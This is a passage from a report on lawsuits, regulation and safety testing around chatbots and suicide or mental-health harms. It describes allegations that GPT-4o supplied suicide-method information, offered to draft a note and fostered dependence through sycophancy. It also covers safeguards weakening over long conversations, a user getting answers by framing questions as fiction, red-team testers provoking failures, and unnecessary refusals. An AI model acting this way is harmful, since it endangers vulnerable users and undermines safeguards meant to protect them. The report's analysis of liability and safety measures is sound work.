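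California has since put a similar principle into statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, or that someone else was also at fault.

The main cases since Moffatt's are American, and no court has decided any of them after a trial:

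| Case | Court | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | British Columbia tribunal | Decided in February 2024; airline liable |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Federal court in Florida | Judge let most claims proceed in May 2025; later settled |
| Raine v. OpenAI | California state court | Allegations, which OpenAI denies |
| Florida v. OpenAI | Florida state court | Allegations, filed in June 2026 |
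| Eight states v. OpenAI | A court in each state | Allegations, filed in October 2026 |

### Product or speech

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI, including one modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. He died moments after that chatbot messaged him, according to legal filings described in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Judge rejects AI chatbots' free speech defense following teen's death*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. In later testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) criticised the design of such products, including a memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

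The defendants asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case. At that stage, an American judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides whether the law would then offer a remedy. Conway's order of 21 May 2025 therefore didn't find that the chatbot had harmed Sewell.

One question was whether Character.AI is a product, because a chatbot has something in common with both a machine and a book. Under a rule called strict liability, American law lets people sue the maker of a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. The rule doesn't usually extend to ideas in a book. In 1991, a federal appeals court held that the contents of a mushroom guide were not a product and rejected a claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on it.

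Conway treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. Futurism reports that she let the product liability claims proceed against the company, its founders and Google, but dismissed the claims of intentional infliction of emotional distress.

The line between design and expression is easy to draw for an age check and much harder for a failed guardrail. If a chatbot answers a suicidal message with encouragement, the reply's words harm the user, but those words depend on training and filters that the company designed. Lu and colleagues improved such replies by adjusting a model's activations without changing the conversation. A plaintiff could therefore call nearly any bad reply a design defect, and the company could call it expression.

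The European Union has settled part of this question through legislation. Its new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and covers medically recognised damage to psychological health. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

The other question was whether the First Amendment barred the suit. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from a free-speech organisation, argues that it should have, because courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output is speech "at this stage", writing that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", so the defence remained partly open. The title of Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech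 Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) slightly overstates the ruling.

Critics reasonably argue that people choose a chatbot for its words, much as they choose a novel. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) calls Conway's answer unfortunate. Even if the output is speech, the company might still be liable for it. Air Canada, for example, had to pay because what its chatbot said was false.

FIRE notes that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal such an order immediately. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, so no jury weighed the evidence and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. The settlement isn't a finding that Character.AI caused the death. Goldman predicted in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the order would encourage more suits and that early wins might give plaintiffs false hope. More suits followed, and by October 2026 OpenAI faced dozens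 of private ones, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

### The design of GPT-4o

The parents of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose death preceded OpenAI's admission about long conversations, sued the company in San Francisco in August 2025. According to their complaint, Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and later began confiding in it. They allege that GPT-4o's memory, sympathetic manner and constant agreement made him dependent on it, and that it discouraged him from turning to his family, gave him information about suicide methods and offered to draft a note. They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected the danger, flagging hundreds of his messages for self-harm, but that the product did not end the conversations.

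In October 2025, the parents amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had relaxed its rules for conversations about self-harm before Adam died. Fault may be easier to prove in this case than when guardrails weaken over a long conversation, because a written rule is evidence of what the company chose to do, while the weakening is a tendency that emerged from training.

Florida's suit against OpenAI gives the fullest account of what a plaintiff must prove about design. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June in Highlands County, contains ten counts and also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. It applies two tests for defective design.

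Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in normal or foreseeable use. Florida argues that nobody expects a chatbot to offer suggestions about self-harm unprompted. This argument seems strong when the product is sold as homework help.

Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. The harm may be terrible but very rare, while hundreds of millions of people get some use from the product. Without known failure rates, the public evidence isn't enough to weigh one against the other reliably. Florida also counts the possible extinction of humanity among ChatGPT's risks, because OpenAI's leaders have spoken of it. This is a poor argument, since fears about future AI don't show that GPT-4o was defective.

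Florida also argues that OpenAI could have used a safer design, but the proposals in its complaint are vague: a chatbot "without the harm-causing features", more safety testing and more attention to the company's own scientists. Plaintiffs could instead propose a limit on conversation length, which was clearly feasible because Microsoft capped Bing's conversations in February 2023, more than a year before GPT-4o came out. GPT-5.4 replied better to the same users' messages, but that doesn't show OpenAI could have built such a chatbot in 2024.

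### Warnings

A product can have a sound design and still be unlawful if the maker knew of a danger and did not warn people. Florida alleges that OpenAI never warned that ChatGPT might volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence. Iowa also complains of missing warnings and restrictions, especially for minors (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*).

The failure-to-warn claim depends partly on when OpenAI learned that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. OpenAI said publicly that they can in August 2025, four months after Adam's death, but did not say when it had learned this. If internal records show that it knew earlier, the claim becomes much stronger. Microsoft publicly described Bing's trouble in long sessions in 2023, though its account did not concern suicide.

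A plaintiff may also have to show that a warning would have changed what happened. Adam's parents might have acted on a warning even if Adam would have ignored it.

### Causation and the user's conduct

In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death. It argued that he had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. These arguments are relevant, but they can't settle the matter, because the alleged failure is that the chatbot often gives the right answer but sometimes gives a dangerous one.

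American courts have often treated suicide as the person's own independent act, which breaks the chain between someone else's wrong and the death. The plaintiffs have to overcome that tradition and also show that the chatbot made a difference. Statistics alone would rarely do it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 1,000 vulnerable users would come to serious harm without a chatbot, and 30 do with one. If the chatbot saved nobody, then:

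Probability that it made the difference = (risk with chatbot − risk without) / risk with chatbot = (30 − 20) / 30 = 1/3

A civil court normally requires a plaintiff to show that a claim is more likely than not to be true. On these figures, the chatbot harmed 10 of the 30 people, so each has a one-in-three chance of having been harmed by it and could not prove it from the statistics alone. The statistics would be enough only if the chatbot more than doubled the risk, and nobody has measured that risk.

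Plaintiffs therefore rely on the details of each case. The chat log gives them an unusual advantage, because a jury can read what the chatbot wrote, what the person wrote back and how soon the harm followed. But a jury can't tell from the log what would have happened after a better reply. Florida's complaint calls OpenAI's conduct a "substantial factor" in the harm, a phrase that allows for several causes, such as an illness and a chatbot that made it worse.

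OpenAI also argued that Adam had misused the product. Its terms require parental consent for users under 18, though Florida alleges that children can open an account by entering a false date of birth. The terms also forbid users to bypass its safety measures. Adam's parents allege that ChatGPT told him it could answer if his questions were for a story. Misuse is a weaker defence when the maker could have foreseen it, and a company that trains a model to play characters can expect users to present real intentions as fiction.

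Many American courts can reduce an award by the plaintiff's share of the fault. If a jury set the damages at $1 million and put 30% of the fault on the user, the company would pay $700,000. A child's share would usually depend on what one could expect of a child that age.

The Raines' claims remained untested in December 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families who had taken their cases to a San Francisco courtroom and did not yet know whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. California's courts have joined many of the private suits into one coordinated proceeding, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Plaintiffs are still filing new suits. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother who blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. Tech Justice Law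 (2026), which represents several plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

### Suits by the states

A state can avoid some of these problems by suing under consumer protection law. Florida's statute prohibits conduct likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment, so for that claim the state doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Wilful violations carry penalties of up to $10,000 each, and the complaint defines "wilful" to include conduct that the company should have known was deceptive. If a court counted each of 100,000 misled users as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $1 billion.

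The Florida Attorney General's Office also challenges humanlike design itself in its complaint, alleging that OpenAI deceives people about what ChatGPT is when the chatbot calls itself "I" or writes as if it had emotions. The experiments give this claim mixed support. The word "I" alone did not make a chatbot seem more humanlike, but larger sets of humanlike behaviours did. Although participants in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' study knew that they were talking to a chatbot, which helps OpenAI's case, most still rated it as conscious, which supports Florida's claim. The state would still have to link that impression to some harm.

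Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June, in what his office calls the first lawsuit of its kind by a state (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). On 28 September, Florida asked the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. This request is part of the June lawsuit, according to Rohrer's *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (2026). The attorney general had also opened a separate inquiry into possible criminal charges.

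On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The headlines from the attorneys general of Arizona (*Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*) and Nebraska (*Archived News*) match almost word for word. Bernard and Hendrix found that the complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling ChatGPT safe when it was not. They cite the chatbot's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulates users to keep them engaged. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

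Eight complaints share much of the same text, so they should not be counted as eight independent investigations. Iowa's petition also cites private lawsuits, whose claims are themselves unproven. The Iowa Attorney General's Office had justified hiring outside lawyers partly because such claims "have not been litigated to judgment in any court".

The states suing OpenAI want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose penalties and damages, and some also want limits on AI models that improve themselves, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, and that no system can be perfect. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the alleged incidents may predate ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI introduced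 in August. Later safeguards would matter to what a court orders OpenAI to change, but they wouldn't excuse earlier conduct. The watchdog group Common Sense Media reported in October that some of the new protections didn't work as intended.

### Rules aimed at humanlike design

Lawsuits come after the harm, and a court may not rule on GPT-4o until years after OpenAI has replaced it. Several governments have instead told companies in advance what a humanlike chatbot must do.

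California's Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to operators of companion chatbots, which it defines by their ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Operators must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York's companion chatbot law, in force since 5 November 2025, leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

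China's rules on humanlike interactive AI took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 went much further than the American laws. It barred providers from making the replacement of social contact or the encouragement of dependence a design goal, and required them to step in when a user showed signs of extreme emotion or addiction. If a user spoke explicitly of suicide, the draft required a human to take over the conversation and notify a guardian or emergency contact.

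The EU's AI Act applies most broadly but requires the least. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to design any system that talks to people so that users know it is an AI, unless this is obvious.

| Rule | Disclosure | Crisis response | Minors | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Tell users it is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled | Published protocol, with referrals | Reminder at least every three hours to take a break; limits on sexual content | Only through the breaks for minors |
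| New York | At the start, at most once a day, and every three hours of continued use | Detect suicidal statements and refer the user to help | No separate duty | Not directly |
| China (2025 draft) | Tell users it is an AI; suggest a pause after two hours of continuous use | Human takes over; contact a guardian or emergency contact | Guardian's consent for emotional companionship | Detect it and intervene |
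| EU, Article 50 | Tell people it is an AI unless obvious | None | No separate duty | None |

The AI Act separately bans manipulative techniques and exploiting vulnerabilities due to age or disability, when either causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban could cover an extreme case of a chatbot fostering dependence in its users, but a regulator would have to prove much more than a missing notice.

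Which chatbots these laws cover may matter as much as what the laws require. In Kirk and colleagues' survey, most people who sought company or emotional support from AI used a general-purpose assistant. California's wording could well cover ChatGPT. New York's law, however, applies to systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship, partly by asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions, so a company could argue that the law doesn't cover its assistant because it wasn't designed to do this.

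China's approach also has drawbacks. Companies must analyse users' emotions to detect dependence, and users may confide less if expressing distress could lead to a call to their family.

The woman who asked for a goodbye letter had been writing for two hours. In New York, if the law covered her chatbot at all, the next required reminder that she wasn't talking to a human would have come an hour later. The helpline number she received near the start might already have met the requirement to refer her to help.

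## Tests of safeguards built for long and emotional conversations

A helpline number and a reminder every three hours may satisfy the law, but neither stops a chatbot from writing a suicide note. To prevent that, some part of the product has to connect a polite request for a letter with signs of suicide risk in a message from two hours earlier. Companies and researchers have built safeguards to do this and mostly test them by scoring replies in simulated or recorded conversations. These tests can show whether a chatbot's replies improve, but finding out whether people are better off would take a trial with real users.

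### Notes carried between conversations

OpenAI's safety summaries, announced in May 2026, are notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into the next. If the woman who wanted a goodbye letter asked for it in a new chat, ChatGPT might receive a note such as "the user said yesterday that she saw no reason to go on". OpenAI trained ChatGPT to act on these notes, for example by withholding details or suggesting something safer. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a note and how long ChatGPT should take it into account.

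OpenAI tested the update on conversations that imitate high-risk situations. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The notes probably contributed little to these gains, because the model already has the whole conversation in its context, so new training is a likelier cause. Across separate conversations, where the notes matter, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

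OpenAI published no baseline rates, which makes these percentages hard to interpret. If ChatGPT responded safely in 20 of 100 test conversations before the update, a 50% improvement would raise that to 30 and leave 70 failures. If it started at 60, the same improvement would raise it to 90 and leave 10.

OpenAI's figures imply that before the update, ChatGPT failed in at least a third of the long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so one that rose by half must have started at 67% or lower. If OpenAI meant a rise of 50 percentage points, ChatGPT failed in at least half. The test cases were deliberately hard, so the share of failures in ordinary use would be much lower.

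An earlier OpenAI document shows how much clearer the picture is with both rates. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5 on difficult conversations. The first two columns below are OpenAI's figures for acceptable replies, and the other two follow from them:

| Test | August | October | Rise in acceptable replies | Fall in unacceptable replies |
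|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% | 239% | 90% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% | 93% | 95% |
| Self-harm intent | 87.4% | 93.3% | 7% | 47% |

A company could truthfully describe the last result as a 7% improvement or as nearly halving the failures. The apparent improvement also depends on the test. On another OpenAI test of suicide and self-harm, the score rose from 77% to 91%, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*.

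OpenAI also had the safety summaries rated in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An average of 4.34 could mean that most summaries had a trivial slip, or that five in six were perfect and the sixth scored 1. A serious error, such as wrongly recording a plan for suicide, could distort every conversation that uses the summary. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. That is reassuring about ordinary use, but it doesn't show how often a summary made ChatGPT treat a harmless request as dangerous.

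### Scoring the whole conversation

Within a single conversation, a separate program can keep a running score. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, describe one that updates three measurements after every turn: how far the conversation has moved from its opening purpose, how much sensitive information it has accumulated, and whether the chatbot is refusing less often than before. The simplest version takes a weighted average:

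risk = α × drift + β × accumulated information + γ × fall in refusals, where α + β + γ = 1

When the risk passes a threshold, the software can warn the user, log the conversation or apply a stricter policy.

Mishra and colleagues report results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5. The weighted average scored about 0.60 on their reworded test conversations, while a small model trained on artificial conversations scored 0.919 on 972 conversations written by people. Of two existing filters that read the whole transcript, Qwen3Guard scored 0.997 and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695, so access to the full conversation does not by itself ensure accurate detection.

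Tests like these are easy to get wrong. In an older collection of conversations, every harmful one has three user turns and every harmless one has a single turn, so a program that only counted turns would get a perfect score. Mishra and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing conversations of equal length.

The system is designed to detect people who split a forbidden request into innocent pieces or gradually wear down the chatbot's refusals. It would probably work badly for someone in distress. The woman who later asks for a goodbye letter first writes about her despair, then about her job, her landlord and a film, so the drift measurement rises as she seems to recover. The chatbot hasn't refused her anything, so the system can't detect a fall in refusals. To detect a case like hers, a system would have to keep giving weight to what she wrote at the start.

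### When most alerts are false

Even a good detector has trouble with rare events. Take OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and suppose that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. Among a million users:

- 1,500 are in crisis, and the detector flags 1,350 of them and misses 150.
- 998,500 are not, and the detector flags 9,985 of them.

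Only 1,350 of the 11,335 alerts are correct, or about 12%. The detector wrongly flags just 1% of people who are not in crisis, but there are so many of them that the false alerts outnumber the real cases. Catching all 1,500 people in crisis would raise the share of correct alerts only to 13%, while cutting the false-flag rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 57%.

The number of alerts is also a problem. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). With that many users, the detector would produce over 11 million alerts a week. At two minutes each, reading them all would take about 9,400 full-time reviewers.

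An alert that is right 12% of the time is still informative, since the person flagged is about 80 times as likely to be in crisis as the average user. Whether that is accurate enough depends on what the alert triggers. Someone flagged by mistake while writing to a sister in Canada can ignore a helpline banner, but would have good reason to be upset if the police came to the door. A company can therefore set a low threshold for the banner and a much higher one for anything that involves other people.

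Refusing to answer does more harm than it seems to, because it affects people who are at risk as well as those who are not. Someone who has just admitted to wanting to die may take an abrupt refusal as rejection. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which clinically inadequate refusals discouraged people from seeking help. Recent models rarely refuse plainly harmless requests. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% of benign requests on subjects such as suicide prevention research. The goodbye letter is harder to judge because the request could be harmless or a sign of risk. If the model guessed wrong, a question about the sister would do less harm than a refusal.

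Human review removes many false alerts but reduces privacy. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) explains that parents cannot read a teenager's conversations by default. When the automated system and trained reviewers find possible signs of serious self-harm, OpenAI may notify the parents, and it shares only what they need to protect the child. Strangers therefore read private messages, and if the detector performs like the one above, most of those messages come from teenagers who are in no danger.

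A quick human response is possible on a small scale. For Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps*, researchers simulated psychiatric crises on Alongside and Sonar, two apps that schools provide. Within 15 minutes of the first alarming message, a human had reached the account's guardian by phone. Schools know who their pupils are and whom to call, information that general-purpose chatbots often lack. The school apps also have far fewer users than the largest chatbots.

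### Moving the conversation to another model

Routing a conversation to another model is a milder response to an alert, because a false alarm only changes which model answers. OpenAI at first sent conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which are slower. By October 2025, it was instead sending them to an updated GPT-5 Instant if the user was on GPT-5 Auto or a model that doesn't reason step by step. OpenAI made this change so that these users would get a helpful reply sooner.

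How much routing helps depends on how many distressed messages the router detects and how much better the safer model answers them. Suppose the ordinary model gives acceptable replies to 27% of these messages and the safer one to 93%, roughly the two GPT-5 scores for mental health. If the router detects 80% of them, the overall rate is 0.8 × 93% + 0.2 × 27%, or about 80%. If it detects only 30%, the rate is about 47%. OpenAI has described the router but hasn't reported how many such conversations it detects, so the safer model's scores are an upper limit on the share of acceptable replies users get.

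The safer model also receives the earlier conversation, including any bad replies in it. When five models continued the same delusional conversation, Nicholls and colleagues found that some did well and others didn't. A company should therefore test the receiving model on conversations that have already gone wrong. OpenAI does something close to this. In its card for GPT-5.1, it says its offline tests are typically very long conversations that contain bad behaviour from past models.

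### Limits, breaks and endings

A session limit like the one Microsoft put on Bing prevents any failure that needs a long conversation. It should reduce delusional replies, which Moore and colleagues found in their tests became more common as the context grew. But clearing the context deletes the warning signs it contains, so a session limit works much better alongside something like safety summaries.

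A break reminder lets the user decide whether to stop. OpenAI added "gentle reminders" to ChatGPT for long sessions, but announced them together with a retrained model and re-routing and didn't report their effect separately. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can go further and set quiet hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable. A break could let someone sleep, which matters a lot in mania. But if the user returns to the same chat, the model continues from the same text as before.

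Reminders at long intervals also reach few people. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day on average, so hardly any would have seen a reminder set for three hours. The heaviest users would see one, but they may be the least willing to stop. A company could test whether reminders help these users by showing them to a random half and comparing how long each half stays and how they feel some weeks later.

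Some chatbots can end a conversation themselves. In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 this ability for extreme cases of persistent abuse, mainly as a precaution in case the models have welfare of their own. Anthropic instructed the models not to end a conversation when someone might be about to harm themselves or others. That exception makes sense, since a person in crisis would lose the only conversation they were having at that moment. It also means that the feature does not protect the users this report is about, except perhaps someone in a delusional spiral who is not in immediate danger, and even that person could open a new chat at once.

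### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

The case for telling people they are talking to a machine is strongest when they don't know it. Thongbue Wongbandue set out to meet a Meta chatbot that had told him it was real. A truthful answer might have kept him at home, and such an answer does ordinary users no harm.

Reminding people that they are talking to a chatbot is harder to justify when they already know it. Most of Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' participants knew this and still rated the chatbot as conscious. A label saying "AI" is also unlikely to make sycophantic advice less persuasive, since the advice's supposed source made no difference in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

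The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminders that a chatbot is not a person may even harm isolated users. Someone who turns to a chatbot because nobody else listens may feel more alone when reminded that it isn't a person either. A reminder that comes just after a painful disclosure could also feel like a rejection. The distress of Replika's users after their companions changed makes this plausible, although they had lost much more than an illusion about what the companion was.

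This is a prediction about a vulnerable group, and none of the trials that followed chatbot users for weeks varied the reminders. A reminder might instead prompt a lonely person to call a friend. A trial would need to recruit isolated people specifically, because an average over all users could hide harm to a few. Until there is such a trial, it seems sensible for chatbots to answer honestly whenever someone asks, and to avoid interrupting a crisis with a standard notice.

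### Fewer claims of feeling and attachment

A company can train a chatbot to claim less often that it cares, instead of repeatedly correcting that impression. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra not to engage in romantic role play with users it knows or predicts to be under 18, and not to present itself as a substitute for their real relationships. OpenAI also wants the model to avoid encouraging exclusive or dependent relationships with users of any age.

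Training a chatbot to be more reserved is the only one of these safeguards for which something similar has been tested in a large trial. When Kirk and colleagues steered a chatbot to be less relationship-seeking, people became less attached to it over a month, but their emotional and social health was no different on average. So this training can probably reduce attachment, but there is little evidence that it would make the average user happier. It might still help the minority who become dependent. The training can also work unevenly. For example, GPT-5.4 had nearly stopped endorsing delusions but still often talked of awakening and consciousness.

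### What recent models do

Companies publish test results in a system card when they release a model. The September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra includes tests on conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intent can typically be recognized only from the conversation as a whole. OpenAI reports significant gains on all these tests, which it also ran with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of OpenAI's tests for users under 18, including self-harm and emotional reliance.

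Anthropic's recent results are less uniform. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model behaved in line with Opus 4.8 over several turns, but sometimes gave longer and more detailed replies than desirable when the aim was to reduce harm. Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns, but gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Instant also scored slightly worse on mental health than its predecessor, GPT-5 Instant. Because a new model can do worse than the one before it, companies have to repeat these tests with every release. The results given here don't cover GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, which came out in the autumn of 2026.

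Companies also choose their own tests, so outside tests are valuable. OpenAI has partly addressed this concern with MentalHealthBench, an open test it developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. The test covers everyday troubles as well as emergencies, and anyone can run it, including on competitors' models.

Rein and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, had clinicians write the users' side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm and list what a good reply to each should contain. Of the 25 models they tested, the best, Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the median model met 71.4%. The median model scored 94.5% on avoiding harmful content but only 46.0% on calming the situation. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one recommended step toward help, such as a particular crisis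 service. In most of those conversations the model still offered some route to a human, and it offered none in only 5.5%.

Scores were lower in conversations of several turns (68.5%) than in single exchanges (74.2%). This is weak evidence about long conversations, because nearly all of the longer ones had just three user messages. The judges also scored only the last reply, so a helpline number given earlier didn't count. Rein and colleagues separately collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to make Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite misbehave. The testers succeeded in 18, most often by drawing it into sycophancy. This shows that such failures are easy to provoke in one small model, but the test didn't measure how often they happen unprovoked.

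Products for teenagers have done worse in outside tests than in OpenAI's own. Bonifacic (2026) reported in October, in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, that Common Sense Media had tested ChatGPT for Teens, found failures in five key areas and called it an unacceptable risk. This finding can be consistent with Astra's improvement in all six of OpenAI's categories, since a model can improve a great deal and still fall short of what a parent would accept.

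The largest outside test is by Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 versions of models released from May 2024 to July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats to make the users more lifelike. The newest models almost never endorsed suicide, and they reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

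Transluce also compared consumer chatbots with the same companies' APIs, which lack some of the consumer products' safeguards. Apart from showing banners with crisis resources, the consumer versions were not generally safer. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from training the models, with the added safeguards contributing less than the companies' descriptions suggest. However, the comparison may understate the benefit of safeguards such as safety summaries, which can only help a user who has had an earlier conversation.

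The remaining failures often involved writing tasks. Models still helped write fiction about suicide when details suggested the story was about the user, and occasionally helped write farewell notes to loved ones. Axios' *Study* (2026) adds that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly occur in the same reply. A user who asks for a goodbye letter might now get both a helpline number and the letter.
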